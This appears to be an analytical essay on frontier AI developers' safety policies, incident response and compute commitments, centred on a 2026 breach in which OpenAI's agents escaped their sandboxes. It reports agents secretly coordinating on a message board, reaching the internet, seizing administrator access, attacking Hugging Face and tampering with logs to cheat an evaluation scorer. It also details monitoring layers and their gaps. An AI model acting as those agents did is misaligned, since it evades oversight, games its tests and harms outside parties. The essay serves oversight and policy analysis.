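Critics say a promise is worth little if the company can change it before it has to act. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that people had relied on Anthropic's earlier promises, and that abandoning them made future agreements between developers and governments harder. He gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance. In a second post with the same title, he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic could revise it at any time.

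According to thezvi, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thought the original mistake was making such specific commitments at all. He preferred ambitious goals. Developers who defend amendments point out that they wrote the early rules before they knew what dangerous models would look like or how to test them. Anthropic also cites the problem of pausing when other developers do not.

If developers rewrote the clauses because they knew too little when they first wrote them, they would have made the changes as they learned more, whether or not a pause was near. Changes meant to avoid an inconvenient rule would have come just before the rule applied, and most would have weakened it.

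| Change | Date | What the developer knew or soon found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to define tests a level ahead | March 31, 2025 | ASL-3 took effect within two months |
| OpenAI adds the rival clause | April 15, 2025 | It had no Critical model, but expected models to pose severe risks "soon" |
| Anthropic narrows ASL-3 security | May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 took effect later that month |
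| Anthropic drops the pledge to pause | February 24, 2026 | Two weeks earlier, it had said its AI research threshold was increasingly difficult to rule out |
| Anthropic narrows the AI research threshold | July 8, 2026 | It declared the threshold met four months later |
| OpenAI announces a rewrite | August 18, 2026 | Eleven days earlier, it had been unable to rule out that Astra was Critical |

None of these changes came long before the developer might have had to act. This timing weakens the claim of ignorance but doesn't refute it, because a developer also learns most about a dangerous capability when its models are close to having it. The direction of each change and the reasons for it are better evidence than its timing.

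The May 2025 change is the hardest to defend. It made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic had to meet it. Anthropic's argument about theft may well be right, but Anthropic had reconsidered which attackers the standard covered only seven months earlier, and the change log lists no new discovery since then.

Version 3.0 is harder to judge. When Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause, it should have expected rivals to keep going. However, it had also hoped that others would adopt similar policies and that governments would turn them into law. In the announcement, which The Indian Express quoted, Anthropic said that only parts of this had worked out, which it could not have known in 2023. It also made the change before any rival had put it in the position it feared, which is better than waiting for a pause to become due. But it removed the general pledge when it could have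 added an exception for the problem it described.

OpenAI's rewrite came latest, but OpenAI said it was meant to make the rules stricter. A late change that adds safeguards doesn't raise the same suspicion as one that weakens them, although nobody can judge a rewrite from its announcement alone.

Anthropic's AI research threshold covers a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, roughly a doubling of the usual rate. In July 2026, Anthropic specified that large gains from AI tools would not count if other factors were slowing progress enough to keep the overall rate steady. This made the threshold harder to meet, but Anthropic still declared that it had been crossed.

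On November 2, Anthropic told investors in its stock-market listing documents that it might soon meet the threshold, as IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reported. Three days later, METR published a study based on Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate was uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

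Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on any existing model. Anthropic believed its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

Under the pledge that Anthropic gave up in February, crossing the capability threshold without adequate safeguards would have required a pause. Under version 3.4, a delay also depends on what competitors are doing. Other plans do apply after the crossing, such as keeping central logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for problems. But Anthropic could declare the crossing without committing itself to stop anything, so the declaration is little evidence of whether the company would have declared it as readily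 if that had meant stopping work.

Anthropic was also considering an amendment to ensure that humans stayed in control of developing its most advanced models. Anthropic's policy allows a new version to take effect on the day it is published, and OpenAI's framework has no notice period either. A rule that any weakening amendment must wait several months before taking effect would address much of the critics' complaint while still letting developers correct their mistakes.

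### Safety cases before training continues

Under a threshold clause, training continues until someone finds that the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would instead require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim, before a frontier reinforcement learning run could proceed. The run would be delayed if the evidence were missing or nobody had time to assemble it.

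OpenAI's 2025 framework already contains much of what such a case would need. Suppose the main claim is that a model will not cause severe harm during training. A supporting claim might be that the model cannot act outside its test environment because the developer has limited its internet access, credentials and permissions. OpenAI suggests testing this with "canary evaluations", in which the model tries to break simpler versions of the controls. If it succeeds, the developer is warned before the model can defeat the real ones.

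Another claim might be that monitors would catch a harmful action in time. To test this, people can play the part of a misbehaving model, or train a model to misbehave, and measure how often the monitors detect the misbehavior. The developer would then estimate the remaining risk and list the weaknesses in its evidence. If the developer tests each claim separately and one fails, staff know what they have to fix before the run can resume.

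It is hard to decide when an argument is good enough. Anthropic's policy also relies on "strong" arguments, and the company acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer outside bodies to judge these assessments. If the executives who want the run to continue also approve the safety case, it may become another document that staff write after the decision.

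OpenAI took a similar approach to the work it suspended in August. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that runs would wait "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Without a restart date, staff have no deadline that could force an early decision, but they have a reason to argue that the requirements are too strict.

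Some newer rules leave less to judgment. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI described safeguards for research, internal use and external release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training takes place without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. In research work, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Someone must still decide when to resume work after an automatic stop.

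### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Under its new rule of November 2026, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The rule restricts only this use, so staff can use the model for security, alignment and safety work as soon as Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. Mathur reported that the company described the rule as an experiment and might lengthen the wait.

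The wait is meant to slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next, and to give researchers time to examine the new one. It delays progress by less than its full 14 days because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days delays progress by *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days. For example, if *s* is 1.5, the work researchers do in 14 days with the old model would take about 9.3 days with the new one, so the delay is about 4.7 days. The table also shows the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

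| How much faster research is with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

A 14-day wait is therefore more useful for testing than for slowing progress. It does slow progress more as models get better at research, which is when slowing it would matter more. The rule sets the length of the wait but doesn't require any particular test result. The exemption for safety work could also be hard to apply, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is alignment work but also makes the model a better research assistant.

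Outsiders could check compliance with the rule fairly easily, which is an advantage over a capability threshold. The company's records should include both the date training ended and the date researchers first used the model.

### A limit that applies to everyone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants developers to slow down but does not support a general pause. He called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The essay appeared as Anthropic postponed its next large training run by six weeks. Amodei also called for a law to prevent developers from training or deploying models past certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, since voluntary promises fail if even one company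 ignores them.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and other leaders of the company have also proposed a limit for all developers. The shared thresholds that OpenAI called for on November 30 have the same aim as Amodei's law, but until governments or the companies make the thresholds binding, each developer can wait for the others to act first.

Under the existing escape clauses, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if one rival lacks comparable ones, and Anthropic promises to match its competitors only if all of them can make strong safety arguments. A single careless company can therefore release the others from their promises, even when most of the industry is careful. If there are five rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five do is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. At 80% each, it is about 33%.

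A shared limit also requires developers to know what is happening inside one another's companies. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either of its two scenarios applies and will have to use its "best judgment".

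## Incident response: the Hugging Face breach and the rules that followed

A developer usually has time to debate whether a model has reached a capability threshold. When a model is already doing something it shouldn't, the developer relies on a routine that companies with large computer systems have used for many years. Monitoring software detects unusual activity and sends an alert. If the alert looks urgent, the software pages the on-call responder, an engineer who must answer at any hour during a shift. The responder works out roughly what is happening and assigns the incident a severity level, which determines who must be told and how fast they must act. For example, a slow web page can wait until morning, but an intruder with an administrator's password should bring in security specialists and executives at once.

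Responders then contain the problem by disconnecting machines, cancelling passwords or shutting programs down. They recover by repairing the system and switching it back on, and the people involved then review what happened. The response can fail if the responder sets the severity level too low, because the people who would have ordered containment never hear of the problem. It can also fail if the company recovers before it understands the cause, since the intruder may come back.

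OpenAI made both mistakes in the summer of 2026, although its governance framework from May already included a procedure for detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents.

### Six weeks of warnings

The incident began on an internal server that supplied software packages to models in training and testing. The models were acting as agents that could run programs and use tools, and each worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Many sandboxes had no internet access, but the package server had a limited connection. In May 2026, agents found that they could leave notes for one another on the server, and by May 26 they were using it to reach the internet. The table, based on OpenAI's technical report on the breach, counts back from July 11, when agents first got into Hugging Face's systems.

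| Date | What OpenAI staff knew | What they did | Time before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board and reaching the internet against its restrictions | OpenAI reports no stop | About six weeks |
| June 27 | Agents in a hacking evaluation were scanning the internal network | Advised that the evaluation need not stop | 14 days |
| July 5 | Somebody had gained administrator control of the package server | Took the server offline and began repairs | 6 days |
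| July 7 | The rebuilt server blocked the known routes | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations | 4 days |

OpenAI did not say which team noticed the activity in late May, whom that team told, or who could have stopped the work. A stricter rule would have required the team to stop the run and tell the security staff the same day about any unauthorised internet access, without first deciding whether the behaviour was important.

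Missing this signal lost OpenAI time and may also have affected the model's behaviour, because training continued. According to the technical report, the agents that built a new message board in July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to this model, as did attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of tools. Training then reinforced some of this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to repeat it.

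The responders on June 27 knew more. They traced the alert to ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, and saw that its agents were using the package server as a message board and a way into the network. They still needed to establish whether the agents had stayed within their limits, because an evaluation of hacking produces signs of hacking even when agents stay within them. Agents had already exceeded those limits on June 26 by gaining administrator access to the server, and OpenAI reports finding evidence of this only on July 5.

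The on-call staff gave advice, and OpenAI has not explained who had final authority. A stricter rule would have listed the systems each evaluation was allowed to access and required the evaluation to stop as soon as it accessed any other, even if the staff understood why it had done so. It would also have raised the severity level automatically, so that a security leader learned of the incident that day.

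By July 5, the people handling the problem clearly had the authority to stop things. They took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and told the server's maker about the flaw. But they didn't know about the message board, which the on-call responders had seen only eight days earlier.

OpenAI resumed the evaluations after blocking the routes it knew about. The repair wiped the message board as a side effect. Less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents found another way to the internet, and later that day they set up a new board.

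A stricter restart condition would have required OpenAI to account for everything the agents had done since they first got in, which would probably have uncovered the notes in the storage it had preserved. OpenAI would also have had to run a few agents in the rebuilt environment under close watch. OpenAI recorded three failed attempts to reach outside addresses within 12 hours of the rebuild, so a trial of a day or two might well have given a warning. The trial could still have missed the new flaw, since a handful of agents would search less thoroughly than hundreds.

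OpenAI published two slightly different judgements of these decisions on August 26. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying post that they "should have". Sabin (2026) took the harsher view in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writing that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

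Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's restructuring, argued that the nonprofit that controls OpenAI must answer for the staff's decisions, including how quickly they resumed work after partial repairs. State attorneys general had secured commitments from OpenAI about such decisions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contained essentially none of the employees' reasoning for their choices. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the responders on June 27 seriously considered stopping the evaluation, or whether they felt any pressure to let it run.

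### The breach and the search for its source

Nobody at OpenAI with the power to stop the breach appears to have known about it at the time. The company used software to monitor models' written reasoning during many training runs, but not during the evaluations involved. Between July 11 and July 13, agents looking for solutions to their evaluation tasks ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

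Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board, according to Greenblatt's summary. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it, including by trying to tamper with logs. Responders use logs to reconstruct what happened, so a developer needs to keep copies that the agents cannot reach.

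The investigators focused on July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. Their work is independent evidence of what the agents did during the breach, but it contains little about the staff's decisions in May, June and early July. Almost all the evidence about those decisions comes from OpenAI.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI already knew that its agents had taken over one of its servers less than two weeks earlier. A stricter rule would have required a company that runs hacking evaluations to search its outgoing traffic after an unexplained attack on a service its models might use. A search on July 17 could have found the connection three days sooner, before agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster on July 19.

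OpenAI's own alert that day concerned activity inside OpenAI. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but had no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face, which had been investigating the same incident, had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the name of OpenAI's package server.

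OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off outgoing network access and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By July 23, it had reports that all work with the model family had stopped. But on July 29, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down another version that was still in light use. The difficulty of finding everywhere the models were running helps to explain why the company later built a central stop.

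### From a security problem to a misalignment problem

OpenAI at first treated the breach mainly as a security issue, according to its paper *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. It later concluded that the cause was misalignment, meaning that the models behaved in ways their developer did not intend. The label affects the response because responders to a security incident look for the flaw that let the intruder in and repair it. They did this on July 5 and then put the same models back to work in an environment with other flaws the models could find.

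In its August report, OpenAI said it was adding a protocol for misalignment to its existing incident plan. Certain kinds of behaviour will require escalation, and the severity level will determine the response. OpenAI's examples are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another company's security controls. The team had already seen the first two in late May, so this rule would have required it to report them. The examples closely fit the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI wrote them afterwards, and it acknowledges that future incidents may look different.

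The August report lists stopping work, restarting it, isolating systems and notifying those affected as decisions that need an owner, but it does not name the owners. Outsiders therefore still cannot tell whether the person who approves a restart will be someone who wants the evaluation's results.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule is more definite, but the 30 minutes start only when OpenAI pages the staff. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring finding something of concern. A problem could also go unnoticed until the next check. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reported that OpenAI was moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart for frontier training runs. If the check, the alert and the pause each took the full 30 minutes, a model could act for about 90 minutes in total.

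In July, a 90-minute response would have been fast enough to prevent the breach if it had started when agents first reached the internet, three days before they got into Hugging Face. It would have been too slow once the attack was under way, because on July 11 agents took only 29 minutes to go from uploading a file to sharing Hugging Face's credentials on their message board. The rule therefore depends on an early trigger, such as an escape from the sandbox.

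The published wording also leaves responders some freedom. OpenAI "expects" them to pause, and the technical report describes ending an experiment as an option. OpenAI was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page.

### The central stop

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a research job from getting any more output from a model. Each job has an identification number. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that whenever a job requests output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. A person or a monitoring system can stop the job by withdrawing that permission. OpenAI says this takes effect within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions so that it doesn't have to make every check afresh.

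This design is more reliable than asking each research program to shut itself down. Researchers change their programs constantly, and any of them could have a faulty off switch, whereas far fewer pieces of software run the models. The system also denies requests if Control Room fails, so an attacker cannot keep a job running by disabling it. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the system already covered research on frontier models and would soon cover the rest.

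The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the instruction, so they exclude the time taken to notice the problem and decide what to do. The stop applies only to the model's output, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* pointed out that the rest of the research program may continue running. In July, agents left administrator accounts and working programs on other machines. Stopping the model would have prevented it from giving new commands, but responders would still have had to find and remove those accounts and programs.

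### The September incident and the replay

OpenAI had already published its 30-minute rule when an incident tested it in September. During a training run, a model found a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Both times are OpenAI's own measurements. Detection was much faster than in July, when agents had been entering and leaving OpenAI's systems for days before an alert exposed them.

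The response was much slower than the detection. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reported that somebody had to shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped at all. If this alert had the highest priority, as an escape to the internet presumably should, staff missed their deadline by about two hours.

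The staff apparently thought the run might be allowed to continue because it had not stopped automatically. A pause is not really the default if people expect a machine to make it happen and the machine doesn't. Control Room should make the stop more reliable, and a monitor can now trigger one without waiting for a person. For alerts that still go to people, the rule needs a named person who must stop the run when the 30 minutes are up. OpenAI paused frontier reinforcement learning after this incident while it strengthened its safeguards.

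In October, OpenAI reported that it had run its new monitoring system on the recorded events of July. The system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after agents first escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to intervene. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* noted that OpenAI had done the reconstruction itself and that nobody had published an independent check.

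Even a delay like September's would have left more than 27 of the 30 hours, so the result does not depend on responders being fast, provided they take the alert seriously. On June 27 the software detected suspicious activity and people investigated it within the day, but they let it continue. A replay can show whether the monitoring would have sent an alert, but not what a person would have decided on receiving it.

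The test was also easier than a new incident would be, because OpenAI had spent weeks studying this breach and had adjusted its monitoring methods during the review to catch the same kinds of behaviour. The result also depends on which escape OpenAI counted from. Its timeline puts the agents' first outside connection after the rebuild just after midnight on July 8, about 76 hours before they first extracted data from Hugging Face. A warning 30 minutes after that connection would have given far more than 30 hours' notice, so OpenAI seems to have counted from a later escape, probably on July 9. If so, agents had already been using the internet for well over a day before the replay's alert.

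Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that outside reviewers found previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on July 21, before the company changed it.

### Why most alerts are false

Better monitoring also gives responders more to read. Suppose a developer has 10,000 runs a day, one of which is serious. Its monitoring detects 90% of serious runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it sends 0.9 correct alerts and about 10 false ones (9,999 × 0.001). The chance that any one alert is real is therefore 0.9 divided by 10.9, or about 8%.

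| | Correct pages a day | False pages a day | Share of pages that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 0.9 | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| Detection rises to 99% | 0.99 | 10 | 1 in 11 |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 0.9 | 1 | About 1 in 2 |
| False-alarm rate rises to 1% | 0.9 | 100 | 1 in 112 |
| One serious run every ten days | 0.09 | 10 | 1 in 112 |

Reducing false alarms greatly changes the mix of real and false alerts, while catching more of the serious runs hardly changes it, because there are so few of them. The last row shows a problem for a developer that makes its models safer, because with fewer serious runs and the same monitoring, its responders see even fewer real alerts.

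These numbers are only an illustration. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not disclosed how often Control Room has ended a job or how many false alerts have led to a stop.

A responder who has dismissed eleven false alerts will probably expect the twelfth to be false too. That is a sensible guess, but it makes a weak explanation look sufficient. "It's only the hacking evaluation" would be right most of the time, and on June 27 it was partly right. OpenAI tries to counter this by requiring staff to establish "conclusively" that an alert is false, but a tired person's standard for what is conclusive can slip without anybody noticing. The developer could check for this by having someone else re-examine a sample of dismissed alerts, or by planting test alerts to see how many the responders catch.

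Ten false pages a day would also take five hours from each person who has to look, if every page needs the full 30 minutes. OpenAI's rule is to page the safety, security and research teams, so even one person from each team would mean 15 hours a day in total.

Stopping by default can still be worthwhile when nobody has been able to tell after 30 minutes whether a page is real. If the page is no more likely to be real than any other, the odds against it are about 11 to 1, so pausing is better if letting a real incident continue would do more than about 11 times as much harm as a needless pause. A breach of another company surely does far more than 11 times as much harm as losing a few hours on one research job.

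Needless pauses are more disruptive when each one covers more than one job. Ten a day would interrupt 0.1% of the runs in the example. If each pause instead stopped all frontier training for an hour, and the pauses did not overlap, the developer would lose ten hours of training a day. Its managers would then have a strong reason to raise the bar for alerts or find exceptions to the rule. A central stop that can end a single job makes the promise much easier to keep. However, some incidents involve many jobs, and stopping one of the 1,200 agents on the message board would not have ended the breach. OpenAI is also developing tools to halt work by type of agent or evaluation.

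OpenAI deals with false alarms mainly by having software check alerts before people see them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of checks. Quick detectors examine patterns inside the model and are set to miss little, so they raise many false alarms. A second model reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent can then review the whole history. For sensitive work, a final check compares that history with network records. NDTV Profit reported that frontier training runs skip the quick detectors and go straight to the second model.

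Suppose the developer in the example adds a check that forwards 95% of real alerts and 10% of false ones. Responders now receive about 0.86 correct pages and one false page a day, so nearly half are real. But the monitoring now catches 85.5% of serious runs instead of 90%, so the developer misses one about every seven days instead of every ten.

OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the quick detectors did not flag, to find out what the detectors miss. If reviewers found two serious cases in that sample, OpenAI could estimate that the detectors had missed about 40 in total.

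Another approach is to pause first and investigate afterwards. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI built before restoring employees' access to its model for long tasks. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. The model cannot do more damage while the user decides, and a false alarm causes only a short interruption. But the user is also waiting for the model to finish the job, and so has an interest in letting it continue. That is acceptable when the model has committed a minor breach of the user's instructions, but someone with less interest in the result should decide when a model has left its sandbox.

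### Anthropic's and Google's procedures

In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to develop internal procedures for emergencies and to practise them in exercises. It gave three examples: pausing training when a model reaches a capability threshold, responding to a security incident involving the files that contain a trained model, and handling severe failures of a released model's safeguards, by restricting access if necessary. The clause did not set a deadline or specify who would be on call. None of the examples covered a model attacking another company during a test, which OpenAI faced a year later.

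The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used the term "response plan" differently. If a model reached a warning level in tests, the company would assess the risk and then draw up a plan. This suits a capability finding, when there is time to think, but it would be little help to an engineer paged at night, because the plan would not exist yet.

Google has published much more about ordinary computer failures. In *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), its engineers recommended that an on-call engineer handle no more than two incidents in a 12-hour shift, since each takes about six hours to handle properly. The developer in the false-alarm example would page its responders between five and six times per shift. Most pages would take far less than six hours to handle, but they would leave responders little time for a real incident.

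The book also describes a team that declares a formal incident if it needs a second team's help to fix the problem, if customers can see the failure, or if an hour of concentrated work has not solved it. This test is useful because nobody has to judge how dangerous the problem is. On June 27, OpenAI's responders were dealing with other people's evaluation, which was misusing a shared server. Stopping the misuse would probably have required a second team's help, so under this test they would have declared an incident eight days before OpenAI did.

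OpenAI's rules are more specific than the clauses in either company's framework, partly because OpenAI had to respond to a public breach. Specific rules allow outsiders to compare what OpenAI promised with what it did, though they do not by themselves make its models safer. In September, outsiders could tell that the procedure had failed because the limit was 30 minutes and the shutdown came after two and a half hours. They could not have made that comparison if OpenAI had promised only to have procedures ready.

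## Compute shortfalls and what is cut first

A 30-minute limit on responding to alerts is useless if the software that sends them isn't running. That software needs chips, as do safety research and evaluations, which use the same machines as training and paying customers. When there aren't enough machines, somebody has to decide what waits. Safety researchers often can't move to cheaper equipment. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that some alignment research depends on frontier models and "significant compute" (computing power).

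Computing power needs a separate rule because a shortage doesn't trigger an alert. A developer may promise safety researchers a share of its computing power and not deliver it, which delays findings it will need later. It may cut back evaluations to meet a launch date and reach a wrong conclusion about the model it is releasing as a result. Or it may run more work than it can monitor, so that a model misbehaves without anyone noticing.

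### The 20% pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by its cofounder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. Its goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the compute pledge. In the opening, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it said it would use the same amount "over the next four years" to work on superintelligence alignment, a problem to which it expected many teams to contribute.

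The team lasted less than a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to the promised 20%. Its chips came from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but leaders routinely refused. The sources said the vice president of research delivered the refusals and the chief technology officer helped make the decisions. Both presumably had other projects that needed the same chips.

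Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the problem worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the problem had existed from the start.

OpenAI dissolved the team that month and folded its work into broader research (Goldman, 2024). In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes wrote that the company presented this as an alternative to keeping the researchers isolated, but he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. The merger removed the only budget that anyone could easily have compared with the pledge.

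Five US senators then asked OpenAI, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, what it was doing to provide the 20% or, failing that, what percentage safety research received. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that OpenAI said it would keep its promise to devote 20% to safety-related research over multiple years. In an August 1 post that NDTV reproduced, Altman described the commitment as allocating at least 20% of "the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

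"Safety efforts across the entire company" is much broader than superintelligence alignment. In 2023, OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If that existing work also counted, OpenAI could meet part of the pledge with computing power it was already using.

The sources were anonymous, but their accounts agreed on the main point and matched what Leike said publicly. They are good evidence that the team received far less compute than the announcement led people to expect. They don't establish that OpenAI broke the pledge as written, because they describe only one team's share, and other teams' work could count toward the pledge.

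### Why nobody could check it

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it at the end. The table shows how much these readings differ for an imaginary company that has 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubles that every year. The last row takes Altman's 2024 wording literally.

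| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original capacity, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the original capacity, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Nearly all of it in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% of whatever the company has that year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

A team that received one unit in the first year would have received the amount due under one reading and 19 units too few under two others. The four years run until July 2027, so if OpenAI may provide most of the compute near the end, nobody can yet say that it has missed the target. A schedule with a fixed amount for each quarter would have settled this.

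Even with a schedule, OpenAI would have needed a record of which jobs used which chips and for how long. Without one, its own managers could only guess how much computing power its many teams had used for safety. Because the company would decide which jobs counted as safety work, someone outside it would also have had to check a sample of them. The pledge provided for neither the record nor the outside check.

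### Evaluations before a launch

In 2024 a letter from Senator Grassley's office cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI's safety team had sped through its testing of GPT-4o. The complaint was about haste, but a shortage of chips has much the same effect. Tests take longer on fewer machines, so if the launch date doesn't move, testers have to drop some tests or make fewer attempts at each.

Running fewer test attempts makes a model look safer. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, testers who make 50 attempts have a 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%, chance of seeing at least one success. If they have compute for only ten, the chance is about 40%, and they would probably report, truthfully, that the model failed every time. A developer can guard against this by fixing the number of attempts before testing starts, publishing that number with the result, and delaying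 the launch if testers haven't finished.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors. Inference is the computing a model does when it produces output, whether for a customer, in a test or while practising tasks in training. The Next Web overstated the estimate by calling it "a fifth of the machine". Monitoring uses about a sixth of the total when it is added to the inference it monitors, and any work that OpenAI doesn't monitor makes its share of all computing smaller.

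The total computing power that monitoring uses is unknown. OpenAI told reporters that it would not pass the cost on to customers but did not disclose how much of its computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At a 20% overhead, monitoring would take another 2% of the company's computing power if the monitored work used 10% of it, and another 10% if that work used half.

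The 20% is also only an estimate of the compute monitoring takes, and OpenAI has not promised to use that much. A monitor that caught just as much with half the compute would be an improvement. OpenAI did commit to monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools.

Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered its riskiest work: internal use of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning runs. IT Brief UK reported that less than 0.1% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents went unmonitored. But according to Jakub Pachocki's account in The Next Web, OpenAI left out the evaluation behind the breach because it had underestimated what the model could do. He did not blame a shortage of chips, but a developer that runs short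 of compute and monitors only its riskiest work would be relying on the same kind of judgement about risk.

### Twelve units short

The developer in the earlier example again has 100 units of work, now spread over a year. Doing all of it with full monitoring takes 120 units of computing power, 100 for the work and 20 for the monitoring, but the developer has only 108. If it runs all the work, the remaining 8 units can monitor 40% of it (8/20). If it keeps full monitoring, it can run only 90 units of work.

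To compare the risks, assume that 100 units of work produce one serious incident a year on average, and that monitoring catches 90% of the incidents in the work it covers.

| | Keep all the work | Keep full monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Work that runs | 100 | 90 |
| Computing power for monitoring | 8 | 18 |
| Work that runs unmonitored | 60 | 0 |
| Serious incidents missed in a year | 0.64 | 0.09 |

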